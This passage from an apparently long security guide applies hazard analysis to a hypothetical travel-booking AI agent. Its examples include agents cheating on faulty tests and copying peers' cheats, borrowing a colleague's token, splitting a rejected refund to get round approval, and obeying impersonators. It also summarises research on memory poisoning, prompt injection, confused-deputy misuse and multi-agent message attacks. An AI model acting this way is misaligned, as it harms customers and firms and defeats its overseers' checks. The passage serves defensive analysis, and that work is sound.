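The choice of model matters most when the agent decides what to save. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested six models with documents designed to plant false memories. When the false memory was meant to influence later actions and the model managed its own memory, GPT-5.5 saved it in 91.5% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 6.5%. The gap was much smaller once a false memory was in the model's context during a related task, where GPT-5.5 acted on it in 79% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 60%. On unrelated tasks, the rates were 13% and 6%.

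Pulipaka and colleagues explain that false memories work best when they resemble useful background, such as a preference or a workflow requirement. A refund rule that comes up during a refund request fits that description. Both models have successors, so the exact rates will become outdated, but a firm shouldn't assume that a model which rarely saves false memories will also ignore one that is already stored.

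An agent that passes ordinary injection tests may still be vulnerable to delayed attacks. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports this pattern in agents that resisted attacks within a single interaction. It also reports that reusable skills, which are saved procedures for a task, were more vulnerable than memory or session context.

### Attempts in the wild

Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were already trying to plant memories in users' AI assistants. In 60 days of email traffic, its researchers found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies. The companies typically hid these prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking a button opened the user's assistant with a request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source.

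Every case involved a real business promoting itself. Microsoft counted attempts, not successes, and says the effect varied between assistants and over time. The report shows that people use the technique, but not that anyone lost money or data through it. Microsoft classifies the attempts under the Memory form of T0080. ATLAS labels that form Demonstrated, which does not mean that only researchers have used it.

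A hotel could try the same thing on the booking agent by asking it to remember the hotel as the best choice for families. The agent might then recommend that hotel to every family whose plans changed. None of H1 to H4 covers this, because the customers agree to the change and get what they pay for. The analyst should ask the firm whether biased advice is a loss it wants to prevent, and if so, add a hazard.

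### What delay does to the analysis

By the time somebody at the firm notices the wrong refund in May, the stranger's email is two months old. The customer's email contains nothing suspicious, and each tool call in the session looks normal. Microsoft's *Guarding AI memory* (2026) notes that investigation is harder when an attack takes effect outside its original context, and that human review is harder because changes to memory usually happen separately from the user's interaction. The booking firm's manager approves refunds, but nobody checks the notes the agent saves to memory. To trace the refund back to March, the firm would need records such as snapshots of that memory.

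The analyst also has to consider exposure time, which is how long the note can influence decisions before someone removes it. If the firm gets three late cancellations a day and the note lasts 60 days, the note could affect 180 decisions, so even a small effect on each one adds up.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured this in five memory systems by planting one false instruction and then giving the agent a series of ordinary tasks. In the test most like a busy support inbox, they first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations. In the most vulnerable system, the attack affected only 5.3% of later tasks, but 45% of the runs had at least one affected task. In another system, Letta, the attack affected no later tasks.

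The effect may not fade with time. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *After the Attacker Leaves*, planted instructions in agents' memory files and scheduled tasks, then ran five more sessions. They found no steady decline, because the software loaded the same files each time. In longer runs without the 50 earlier conversations, Yang and colleagues saw the effect decline in four of their five systems. It did not decline in Letta, and they attribute this to a part of Letta's memory that always stays in the context. The booking firm should therefore find out whether its agent loads all its notes every time or searches for relevant ones.

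The hazard analysis also can't assume that the agent will clean up its own memory. Xu and colleagues told three models that they could inspect and edit their memory and challenge anything suspicious. None of the models corrected or deleted an entry in the five later sessions.

Restoring a backup can bring back a false rule that the firm has already deleted. When the agent's notes are in the same database as the bookings, every nightly backup since the stranger's email contains the rule. If the firm deletes the note in May, then restores the previous week's backup a few days later because of an unrelated fault, the rule returns with the bookings. A backup from before the email wouldn't contain the rule, but it would also be missing two months of genuine bookings. The firm should back up the notes and the bookings separately so that it can restore one without the other.

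Deleting the original note may not be enough either. After paying the customer in May, the agent might save a new note that it "refunded €190 for a late cancellation, as usual", which looks like a precedent. In tests with attacks tuned to each memory system, Yang and colleagues found that some or all of the false content came from later copies in 37% to 63% of the sessions where the agent recalled it. The firm therefore has to check both the false note and what the agent wrote after relying on it.

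### Mistaken memories without an attacker

The agent can also create a false rule by itself. Suppose the manager approves a €250 refund for a customer who cancelled late because her father had died. The agent notes that late cancellations qualify for refunds but leaves out the reason. In May it pays €190 to someone with no claim, as it did under the planted rule. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this sort of problem, in which information that is valid for one user contaminates an agent's work for another.

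The analyst should record one unsafe action with two causal scenarios, because some controls work for only one of them. A ban on saving rules from strangers' emails would stop the planted rule but not the mistaken one, which came from the manager's genuine decision. If the firm checked the source of each saved note, the mistaken rule might even look more trustworthy than most.

Keeping separate notes for each customer would stop both false rules from spreading to other customers, though the stranger could still use his own note to claim refunds. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) provides some evidence for this separation. It describes experiments in which one user's entries leaked to another from a shared store, and dividing the store by user prevented this. However, the agent could no longer use what it learns from one customer, such as the news that a hotel's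 lift is broken, to help the next. The firm could let staff approve such general notes for sharing, while the payment software checks every refund against the booking's actual terms.

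## Mapping privilege compromise and the confused deputy

A planted note does harm by giving the booking agent false information. The agent can also do harm when all its information is true, if it has a permission it shouldn't have or uses a permission for the wrong person. OWASP's entries on these problems overlap, and a computing accident from the 1970s helps distinguish them.

### The compiler that overwrote the bills

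In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Norm Hardy describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the company gave it permission to write to any file there. Customers could choose a file for the compiler's debugging output, and one named Tymshare's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so the debugging output overwrote the billing data.

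According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and Tymshare, and no way to indicate which it was using. Its permission depended on which program it was, not on whose request it was carrying out, an arrangement known as ambient authority. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became dangerous only when Tymshare added the permission.

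Tymshare's first remedy was a command that let a program choose which of two authorities to use, but some programs soon needed more. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give the right to use it. With capabilities, a customer could have pointed the compiler only to files the customer was allowed to write to.

The booking agent is in the compiler's position when it reads a stranger's email and calls tools with the firm's credentials. The stranger chooses whose records to fetch and where to send them, and the firm's credentials authorize it. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes the same split in browser agents, where the user's logged-in session provides the authority and the web page determines the target. The booking agent is more exposed than the compiler was, because the compiler took a file name from the customer in only one place, while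 any sentence in an email can affect any of the agent's five tools.

*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines a confused deputy by four conditions. Here U is the person asking, D is the deputy, and (o, r) is a right r over an object o, such as the right to read a customer's record.

1. U does not have (o, r).
2. D has (o, r).
3. U sends D a request.
4. As a consequence, D uses (o, r).

None of the four conditions requires malice or hidden instructions. The case of the guest who asked why she had lost her accessible room meets them all, because she had no right to see the other guest's record and the agent used its own access to answer her. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition that requires the person asking to be an authenticated user, such as an employee who asks for everyone's salary, so a stranger's email would not qualify. The broader definition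 suits a hazard analysis better, since the person whose record is disclosed loses privacy whether or not the person asking is authenticated.

### Whose authority, whose request?

The analyst can separate four situations by asking whose authority the action uses and whose request it serves.

| Situation | Whose authority? | Whose request? | Nearest entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege compromise | Rights the agent shouldn't have | Anyone's | T3 |
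| Confused deputy | The agent's proper rights | Someone who lacks those rights | None of its own |
| Identity theft | The agent's rights, used by someone else | The thief's, sent straight to the tools | T9, ASI03 |
| Tool misuse | The agent's proper rights | A customer entitled to what she asks for | T2 |

OWASP's T2 covers many confused deputies as well as the cases in the last row, so the analyst should keep the two in separate causal scenarios.

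OWASP discusses the confused deputy in its guide but gives it no number, so examples appear under other entries. In one T9 scenario, an attacker injects instructions into an email agent, which then sends malicious messages in a legitimate user's name. This is a confused deputy because nobody has stolen a credential or fooled a login page. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI03, a powerful GitHub token (a digital key that lets software use an account) leaks from one agent to another with fewer rights. An attacker then gets that agent to make private code public. Sotiropoulos calls this a confused deputy, but the agent first gained a right it shouldn't have had, then used it for the attacker. The two steps need different controls. Keeping the token out of the handover would prevent the leak, and checking who is asking would prevent the misuse.

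According to a reference card from SANS, a security training company, eight of the ten entries in the agentic Top 10 are fundamentally identity and authorisation failures. That may well be true, but the category is too broad to help the booking firm choose a control.

Each situation leads to a different unsafe action.

| Situation | Unsafe action | Who takes it | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privilege compromise | Leaves the agent with an administrator's rights after a repair, and it deletes bookings | The firm | H3 |
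| Confused deputy | Sends a customer's travel dates to her ex-husband because he asked | The agent | H1 |
| Identity theft | Lets a stolen token keep working | The firm | H1–H3 |
| Tool misuse | Moves the right customer's trip to the wrong week | The agent | H3 |

In one of OWASP's T3 scenarios, an attacker gets an agent to invoke temporary administrative rights for "troubleshooting" and then exploits a misconfiguration to keep them. Leaving the agent with those rights is an unsafe action that goes on too long, because a permission lasts until somebody withdraws it.

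The unlimited lookup in `query_customers` involves both privilege compromise and a confused deputy. The agent may need any of the 12,000 records, because any customer may write in, but it never needs the ex-wife's record to answer the ex-husband. The analyst should record the broad permission as privilege compromise (T3) and the disclosure as a confused deputy.

An agent can also take rights it wasn't given without an attacker's help. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives rules for judging whether a coding agent has borrowed someone else's identity. In a constructed example, the user's token has expired and the agent finds a colleague's, marked "do not share". It submits code with that token, and the code appears under the colleague's name. Under the rules, finding the token in a shared folder or admitting its use afterwards doesn't excuse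 the agent. In a real run included for contrast, the agent reported the problem and borrowed nothing, so these examples don't show how often agents borrow identities. Similarly, if the booking agent found the manager's password in an old support email, it could use it to approve a €400 refund that was waiting for her.

### A stolen token bypasses the agent

An attacker who copies the booking agent's database token from a server can call `query_customers` directly, much as they could read the records with a stolen database password. OWASP added this attack to T9, noting that it bypasses the agent's conversational interface and guardrails.

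```
FIRM (issues, limits and revokes the token)
  ↓                        ↓
BOOKING AGENT            THIEF with a copy of the token
  ↓                        ↓
TOOLS (accept calls from either)
```

The agent takes no action here, unsafe or otherwise, so the model's resistance to injection, its instructions and the filter on incoming email make no difference. The manager's approval stops the thief from taking the €500 only if the payment service itself requires it. If the agent's software requests the approval instead, the thief can skip that step.

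The unsafe actions therefore belong to the firm, which controls the token. The analyst adds "issue token" and "revoke token" to the diagram and asks the four questions about them:

- **Not taken:** the firm never revokes a token that it knows has leaked.
- **Taken:** it issues a token that works from any computer.
- **Wrong time or order:** it revokes the token a month after the leak, or before the agent has a new one, which leaves requests unanswered (H4).
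- **Too long:** it issues a token that never expires.

T9 also covers impersonation, where an attacker acts through the agent by pretending to be someone else, so the agent's process model is wrong about who is asking. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a researcher asked an agent for privileged actions and it refused because he wasn't its owner. He then changed his display name to the owner's and tried again in a different channel. The agent accepted the name and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and hand over administrator access. A better-protected token wouldn't have prevented this, so T9 needs one row in the crosswalk for impersonation and another for theft.

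### Two safe permissions that are unsafe together

Suppose the booking firm had built its agent in stages. In January, the agent gets `read_inbox` and `send_email` and answers general questions about luggage and visas. A separate reporting program uses `query_customers` to count bookings for the finance team. In April, the firm gives `query_customers` to the agent too, so it can answer questions about bookings.

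| Who has the permissions | Can read customer records | Can email outsiders | Can send records out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in January | No | Yes | No |
| Reporting program | Yes | No | No |
| Agent from April | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A reviewer who looked only at the April request would probably approve it, because the permission was read-only and another program had used it for months without trouble. Once the agent had the permission, a stranger's email could get it to send out customer records (H1). As with Hardy's compiler, nothing was faulty beforehand, but the new permission made an existing permission dangerous.

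The firm again takes the unsafe action, by granting `query_customers` to an agent that can email any address. The context that makes this unsafe is a permission the agent already has, so the analyst must recheck tool pairs whenever the firm adds a tool.

The firm can leave both permissions in place but make one depend on the other, so that once the agent has looked up a customer, it can email only that customer until the task is finished. The software that enforces this has to remember earlier calls. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and names limits on combined actions as one of the two main gaps that remain.

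### How firms authorise agents in practice

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) reports a Cloud Security Alliance survey on how agents identify themselves to other systems. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

| Identity the agent uses | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| An application or workload identity | 52% |
| A shared or generic service account | 43% |
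| A dedicated identity of its own | 36% |
| A human user's identity | 31% |

An agent on a shared account gets every right attached to that account, whether or not it needs them. In the survey, 74% of respondents agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require, though most of those agreed only "somewhat". A third didn't know how often their agents' credentials changed.

The survey had 228 responses, and SecurityBrief reports that Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, funded it and helped write the questions. The Cloud Security Alliance's announcement, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), also overstates one result. Its title refers to the 68% who couldn't distinguish agents from humans "very clearly", but some of them may be able to do it reasonably well.

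Direct measurements of tool servers are more worrying. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found 7,973 live servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. About 41% required no authentication, 29% used fixed tokens or keys, and the other 30% used OAuth, a standard for granting software limited access to an account without sharing the password. *Exposed by Design* (2026), an audit of 414 servers, found that 92% lacked OAuth, though some of those had fixed tokens or keys instead.

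Most of the unprotected servers that Zhou and colleagues examined were tests or demonstrations, but one exposed a company's real customer database, which was meant to stay internal. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home addresses. If the booking firm made the same mistake with `query_customers`, an attacker could call it directly, without fooling the agent or stealing its token.

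OAuth doesn't guarantee safety either. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in each. They could test only publicly reachable servers that let new software register automatically, so the result may not hold for more tightly controlled systems.

Frameworks for building agents leave a further gap. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three let developers restrict which tools an agent can use, but by default none checks whether a particular call is allowed, given its amount and recipient. For `issue_refund`, such a framework might confirm that the amount is a number but not that the firm owes the customer anything. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about LangGraph,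 CrewAI and AutoGen. Developers can add their own checks, so the audits describe the frameworks without those additions.

The choice of model matters more when these checks are missing. Mellafe Zuvic cites tests in which 27 models received injected instructions disguised as part of the task. Cheaper models attempted the unauthorised call in 60% of cases on average, compared with 19% for the leading ones. A firm with a busy support inbox has a financial reason to choose a cheaper model.

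### Binding each call to the person who asked

Hardy's capabilities suggest a way to protect the booking agent. The agent can use `query_customers` to look up any customer. The firm could instead send each customer a login link and have the tool return only the bookings of whoever logged in. The ex-husband would get nothing, because he can't log in as his ex-wife, and neither would someone who emailed to ask for everyone who travels in August.

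Kodathala (2026) tests a design of this kind in *aiAuthZ*. Each user signs every message with a secret key. A gateway on a separate machine checks the signature, then allows or rejects the agent's tool calls based on that user's permissions. Email text written to look like it came from the owner has no effect on what the gateway allows.

Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models. The models that completed all eight trials refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway, no attack reached a tool, as expected, because the rules denied those tools to the attacker whatever the model did. A comparison on nine cases from *Agents of Chaos* is better evidence of the value of checking identity. The full design blocked all nine, while a version that checked the details of each call but not who was asking blocked four. In the other five, an impostor asked for something the real owner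 was allowed to do, so the simpler version had to allow it for both or neither. Kodathala wrote the simpler version himself, modelled on another system, so the comparison does not test a rival product.

Identity checks don't stop a malicious instruction that runs under the right person's authority. Suppose a logged-in customer asks about her trip, and the agent reads a hotel message in her booking that contains a hidden instruction to cancel it. She is allowed to cancel, so the call passes. Kodathala's test on banking tasks had the same structure. The gateway blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker, but only because it had a list of approved payees. The list also blocked a genuine first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. Kodathala also notes that permitted calls can still combine into an unwanted result.

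ScopeGate, proposed by Mellafe Zuvic, uses software outside the model to check each call's tool, recipient and amount against limits set by the firm. It allowed none of 48 prepared attacks and none of the 29 unauthorised calls from an attacker that adapted to its refusals. It allowed all 10 legitimate calls, though that is a small sample. An early version had let through a payment whose amount was "not a number", a special value that never counts as greater than the limit. ScopeGate would probably still allow a €190 refund to a real customer with no claim, since the recipient and amount are both acceptable.

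To address stolen tokens, Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker that issues short-lived tokens, each limited to one task and tied to the identity of the program that received it. In 2,000 simulated cases, a compromised agent could reach 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 in the simulation when agents shared one broad token. That ratio depends on the size of the simulated system, so a firm shouldn't expect the same one. A stolen token still worked if the thief could also present the program's identity. Both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles.

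These controls work only if the agent can't bypass them. Kodathala found that when two agent systems kept their own built-in tools for files, web access and system commands, the model used those and never went through the gateway. The booking firm should keep the database and payment credentials on the gateway, so that any call made another way fails.

A support inbox makes identity harder to establish. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) recommends that calls for an interactive user run under that user's identity and that unattended automation use a service account. The booking agent is unattended, but most of its work is for a particular customer. Holidaymakers can't realistically be expected to sign their emails with a secret key, so a login link is more practical. The agent can answer general questions without a login. Some jobs, such as moving 40 guests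 out of a flooded hotel, need the firm's own authority, and a member of staff should start those.

The link also creates a new way to reach H4. A customer who has lost her phone abroad may be unable to log in before the hotel's cancellation deadline, so the firm needs someone who can verify her by other means and act in time.

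## Mapping threats to human approvers and groups of agents

Some of the booking firm's controls, such as having a manager approve refunds above €200, work only if a person notices when something is wrong. Two of OWASP's threats describe how that person can fail to notice, either because they have too many requests to check (T10) or because they believe a false one (T15). Similar problems arise when a second agent does the checking.

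### The manager as a controller

The manager is a controller too, so the analyst can ask the four STPA questions about her approvals. Her process model is what she believes about the customer's claim and the agent's reliability, and her only feedback is the agent's request.

| Question | Unsafe approval | Entry | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not given | A valid €400 claim stays unread behind 300 other requests | T10 | H4 |
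| Given | She approves an invalid €900 refund without reading the request | T10 | H2 |
| Given | She approves it because the agent's summary is false | T15, ASI09 | H2 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent waits for her before cancelling, and she approves after the hotel's deadline | T10 | H4 |
| Lasts too long | She ticks "don't ask again" for a travel agency that later makes invalid claims | T10 | H2 |

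The software determines what happens when nobody answers a request. Nguyen and colleagues list a threat in which a system carries out an action if nobody responds in time, so an attacker submits the request on a Friday with a two-hour limit. If the booking firm's software worked this way, the manager's failure to respond over the weekend would count as approval (H2). If it rejected unanswered requests, valid claims could miss their deadlines (H4). Passing unanswered requests to a second member of staff would avoid both outcomes.

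Sending the manager fewer requests would help with T10, but it would do little for T15 if what she reads is false.

### How often people catch a dangerous request

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so this rate doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled study with 1,053 paid testers is better evidence. Partway through a coding session, a research company replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

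The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than the booking firm's manager. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was replacing most of these requests with an automated check. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, which may mean that people take more care over larger decisions, or may only mean that they disagree with some plans without thinking them dangerous. The firm shouldn't assume that its manager's rate is 13.6%. It can measure her rate by occasionally putting an invalid refund in her queue, with the payment blocked, and recording whether she rejects it.

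The study also shows that a second control can add little protection. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 it missed. Using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the software's. The two controls tended to miss the same commands, even though nobody was trying to fool both.

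People also switch approvals off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review was a factor in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the software had approved actions automatically, a setting some users choose to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, not growing trust. The booking firm therefore shouldn't raise its €200 limit just because the manager has approved every refund below €400 for six months. One practitioner in the study had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the manager rejected a €380 refund, the booking agent could pay it as two refunds of €190 without asking her.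 The payment software should apply her rejection to the whole claim, not only to the call she saw.

### When the agent writes the summary

In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI09, an assistant tells a finance employee that it has verified the policy requirements and that a supplier payment is therefore safe. A poisoned memory entry has influenced that check, and the employee approves the fraudulent payment. The booking agent could similarly write "cancelled within the terms, amount checked" beside a €900 refund that the firm doesn't owe.

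In the hazard log, the analyst can claim the manager's approval as an independent control only where the manager relies on facts that the attacker can't change. Suppose the manager catches nine in ten of the agent's ordinary mistakes. An analyst who treated the approval as independent would expect it to stop nine in ten invalid refunds during an attack too. But an email that gets the agent to request a refund can also get it to write a convincing reason, and the manager might then catch none.

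OWASP's playbook on human oversight recommends AI-written summaries to help reviewers decide faster. The summaries would save the manager time, which helps with T10, but would also give an attacker a way to mislead her. The firm could keep the summary and have ordinary software add the cancellation date, the terms and any earlier refunds from the booking record.

The source of each fact matters because a label can be false. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) gives the example of a "Save draft" button that transfers money, so a confirmation based on the label hides the transfer. Earlier actions matter too, and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes an approval screen that links an action to previous ones and shows their combined consequence. For the manager, the screen could show that a refund is the third on the same booking and brings the total to €900.

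Some facts come only from the customer, such as a doctor's note. The log entry could read:

For H2, refunds above €200, the control is the manager's approval. This control is independent of the agent for the amount, dates, terms and earlier refunds, which the payment software takes from the booking record, but not for the customer's reason, which comes from the email. In the last test, the manager rejected seven of ten invalid requests.

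### Adding a refund checker

The manager never sees refunds of €200 or less. Suppose the firm adds a second agent, the refund checker, to deal with them. The booking agent sends it each request. If the checker approves, it cancels the booking and pays the customer.

```
BOOKING AGENT  → refund requests →  REFUND CHECKER
  ↓ changes to bookings               ↓ cancellations, refunds
BOOKINGS AND MONEY
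```

The firm now has another controller, a channel between the two agents, and two controllers that can change the same booking. The analyst finds two new unsafe actions.

The checker might cancel a trip that the booking agent has just moved (H3). Suppose a customer asks to cancel, then writes an hour later asking to travel the following week instead. The booking agent moves her trip, but the checker is still working on the original request and cancels the trip, even though both agents followed genuine requests. The booking software can prevent this by rejecting a cancellation if the booking has changed since the customer asked to cancel. Two copies of the booking agent could conflict in the same way, so the analyst should ask the developers whether the firm already runs several at once.

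The checker might also pay a refund when neither agent has checked the terms (H2). The request form has a field for whether the terms allow a refund. The booking agent's instructions leave that decision to the checker, so the booking agent enters "yes" whenever a customer asks for money back. The checker takes the "yes" to mean that the booking agent has checked the terms. The firm could test each agent separately and never find this problem. It should remove the field and have the checker read the terms in the booking record.

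People can make the same assumption. Nguyen and colleagues describe requests that pass between several reviewers, each of whom expects the others to catch problems. If the checker also screened large refunds first, the manager might look at them less carefully.

### The multi-agent entries

The analyst earlier ruled out T12, T13 and T14 because the booking agent worked alone. With the checker in place, she has to map them and the related entries.

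| Entry | Place in the control structure | Unsafe action | Hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| T12 Agent Communication Poisoning, ASI07 | The messages between the agents | The checker pays a refund after an attacker alters a request | H2 |
| T13 Rogue Agents, ASI10 | Either agent | A compromised booking agent splits an invalid €570 refund into three requests, and the checker pays them all | H2 |
| T14 Human Attacks on Multi-Agent Systems | Each agent's reliance on the other | The agents pass a stranger's request back and forth until the checker assumes it is valid | H2 |
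| T16 Insecure Inter-Agent Protocol Abuse | The protocol that carries the messages | The checker cancels a booking after a false message that the customer consented | H3 |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Every link between the agents | The checker cancels 40 bookings because the booking agent misread one email | H2, H3 |

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* reports that an attacker who controls none of the agents in a group can still compromise the whole group by attacking their messages. OWASP recommends authenticating messages, which would let the checker detect an altered request. Authentication wouldn't help if a stranger's email had fooled the booking agent, because the false request would then carry a valid signature. The analyst should write a separate causal scenario for each case.

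OWASP also recommends that several agents agree before a high-risk action. Their agreement adds little protection if they use the same model and read the same malicious email, or if they share notes that contain a planted rule. The checker would be more independent if it worked only from the booking record, without the customer's email. It then couldn't judge requests for exceptions, such as those made after a death in the family, so the firm would have to send them to the manager.

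A cascade can start with a mistake, without any attacker. In Sotiropoulos's example of ASI08, a security agent mistakes harmless traffic for an attack, and other agents accept the alert and shut systems down. Similarly, a hotel might write that its pool is closed, and the booking firm's agent might misread this as the whole hotel closing and request refunds for 40 guests on one-night stays. Each refund is below €200 and the terms allow refunds when a hotel closes, so the checker would approve them all. A limit on cancellations per hotel, beyond which a member of staff must phone the hotel, would contain the damage.

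The evidence for these entries is thinner than for most of the Top 10. In their launch post, Sotiropoulos and colleagues name a known attack or incident for six of the ten entries, but not for ASI07, ASI08 or ASI09.

### Cheating that spreads without an attacker

In one of OWASP's scenarios for T13, a compromised agent spreads malicious logic to others. Bad behaviour can also spread between agents that nobody has compromised. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied how this happens with reward hacking, which means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. The study ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, and Vaid wrote down the design and predictions for each one beforehand.

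The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so a correct program would fail it. They were instructed not to tailor code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it wrote code to pass the faulty test anyway. In the team experiments, agents could also read a record of their teammates' code, usually with a label showing whether the system had accepted it.

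| Situation | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before any teammate's work was in the record | 33% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the record | 94% |
| A teammate's cheat in the record after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The reviewer rejected 171 of the 172 cheats it saw, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then read the record cheated. That rate is well above the rate for agents working alone, though the two rates come from different experiments.

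The 33% is the clearest evidence that cheating can start without an attacker, because Vaid had not planted a cheat in those teams. Another experiment traced the cheating to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When given that sentence and an empty record, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams that were not given the sentence.

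Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each network with one planted cheater. Each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. Cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When honest agents posted warnings, 12% of agents cheated after three rounds.

Warnings were much less effective once the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate team experiment, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning if the record labelled the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% if the cheat had no label. A later note that an audit had reversed the acceptance helped only partly, reducing copying from 96% to 68%.

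The evidence that the habit lasts is mixed. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes, the difference was much smaller (39% compared with 32%). In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

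The results depend heavily on the model. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All tasks were programming problems, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the rates don't carry over to refunds.

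The booking firm could still have the conditions for this kind of spread. Suppose its payment software requires a reason code for each refund, and the booking agent discovers that "hotel closed" always works. If both agents can read past refunds marked "paid", they may treat that code as the normal way to get a refund. This would lead to H2 without a malicious email or a compromised agent. Vaid suggests labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. The firm could similarly show the agents only past refunds that staff have checked with the hotel, and keep the rest in a log for staff. However, Vaid hasn't tested whether removing a rejected cheat from the record stops others from copying it.

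## Working back from losses to the catalogue

An analyst who maps a catalogue entry by entry finds mainly what the entries bring to mind. To check the result, she works backwards from a loss, lists the conditions that must all hold for it to happen, and only then looks up attack techniques. If she read the catalogue first, she would tend to explain every loss with an attack.

### From a lost holiday to its causes

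In L3, for example, customers are left without the booking they paid for. A family can end up at a full hotel only if the hotel has no room reserved for them and nobody finds out in time to fix it. The analyst lists ways each condition could come about, then looks for matching entries in the catalogue.

| Condition | How it could come about | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| No room reserved | An impostor cancels the trip | T9 |
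| No room reserved | The agent cancels the whole booking because of a planted note | T1 |
| No room reserved | The firm's database has the new dates, but the hotel never received the change | None |
| Nobody finds out | The impostor's email asks the agent not to send a confirmation | T6 |
| Nobody finds out | The agent confirms the dates from the firm's database without checking with the hotel | None |

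The second condition suggests a control in which ordinary software could compare each booking with the hotel's records a week before the trip and email the family their dates. That would catch a wrong booking whatever had caused it. If the analyst started from T9, she might not think of this control and would more likely look for a better way to verify customers, which wouldn't help with a change that never reached the hotel.

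### The four stages of MATRA

MATRA, the threat modelling method that Van hamme and colleagues published in May 2026, also works back from harm. It has four stages:

1. **Draw a data flow diagram.** This shows the system's processes, its data stores, the outsiders it deals with and the trust boundaries, which are the points where information passes between parts that the firm trusts to different degrees. The analyst uses it to list assets, such as a database or a set of passwords.
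2. **Rate the impact on each asset.** The system's owner judges how much it would hurt the business if the asset leaked, became wrong or became unavailable. The analyst turns these judgements into impact scenarios, such as the theft of customer data.
3. **Build an attack tree for each scenario.** The scenario is at the top. Below it are the objectives that an attacker must achieve, then the techniques for achieving each one, then the vectors, which are the specific ways to use a technique on this system. The analyst consults OWASP, ATLAS and other catalogues only after she has the objectives.
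4. **Estimate the likelihood.** For an attack, she compares the attacker's skill with the skill each vector needs, then considers how likely the vector is to get past existing controls. For an accident, she replaces the skill comparison with how likely the mistake is to occur by itself.

To combine the vectors' ratings, MATRA uses a simple rule. Within an objective, the easiest vector counts, because the attacker needs only one. Across objectives, the hardest one limits the whole, because the attacker needs them all:

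```
scenario likelihood = lowest, across objectives, of
                      (highest likelihood among that objective's vectors)

risk = scenario likelihood × impact
```

Likelihood and impact each go from 1 (low) to 3 (high), so the highest possible risk is 9.

### Stealing data from a booking business

Van hamme and colleagues tried MATRA on a realistic but invented business. A developer who runs an online booking platform uses OpenClaw as an assistant and sends it instructions through the messaging app Telegram. OpenClaw also answers customers' email, runs commands and has full access to the customer database. The researchers identified seven assets and nine impact scenarios, and rated eight of the scenarios as high impact.

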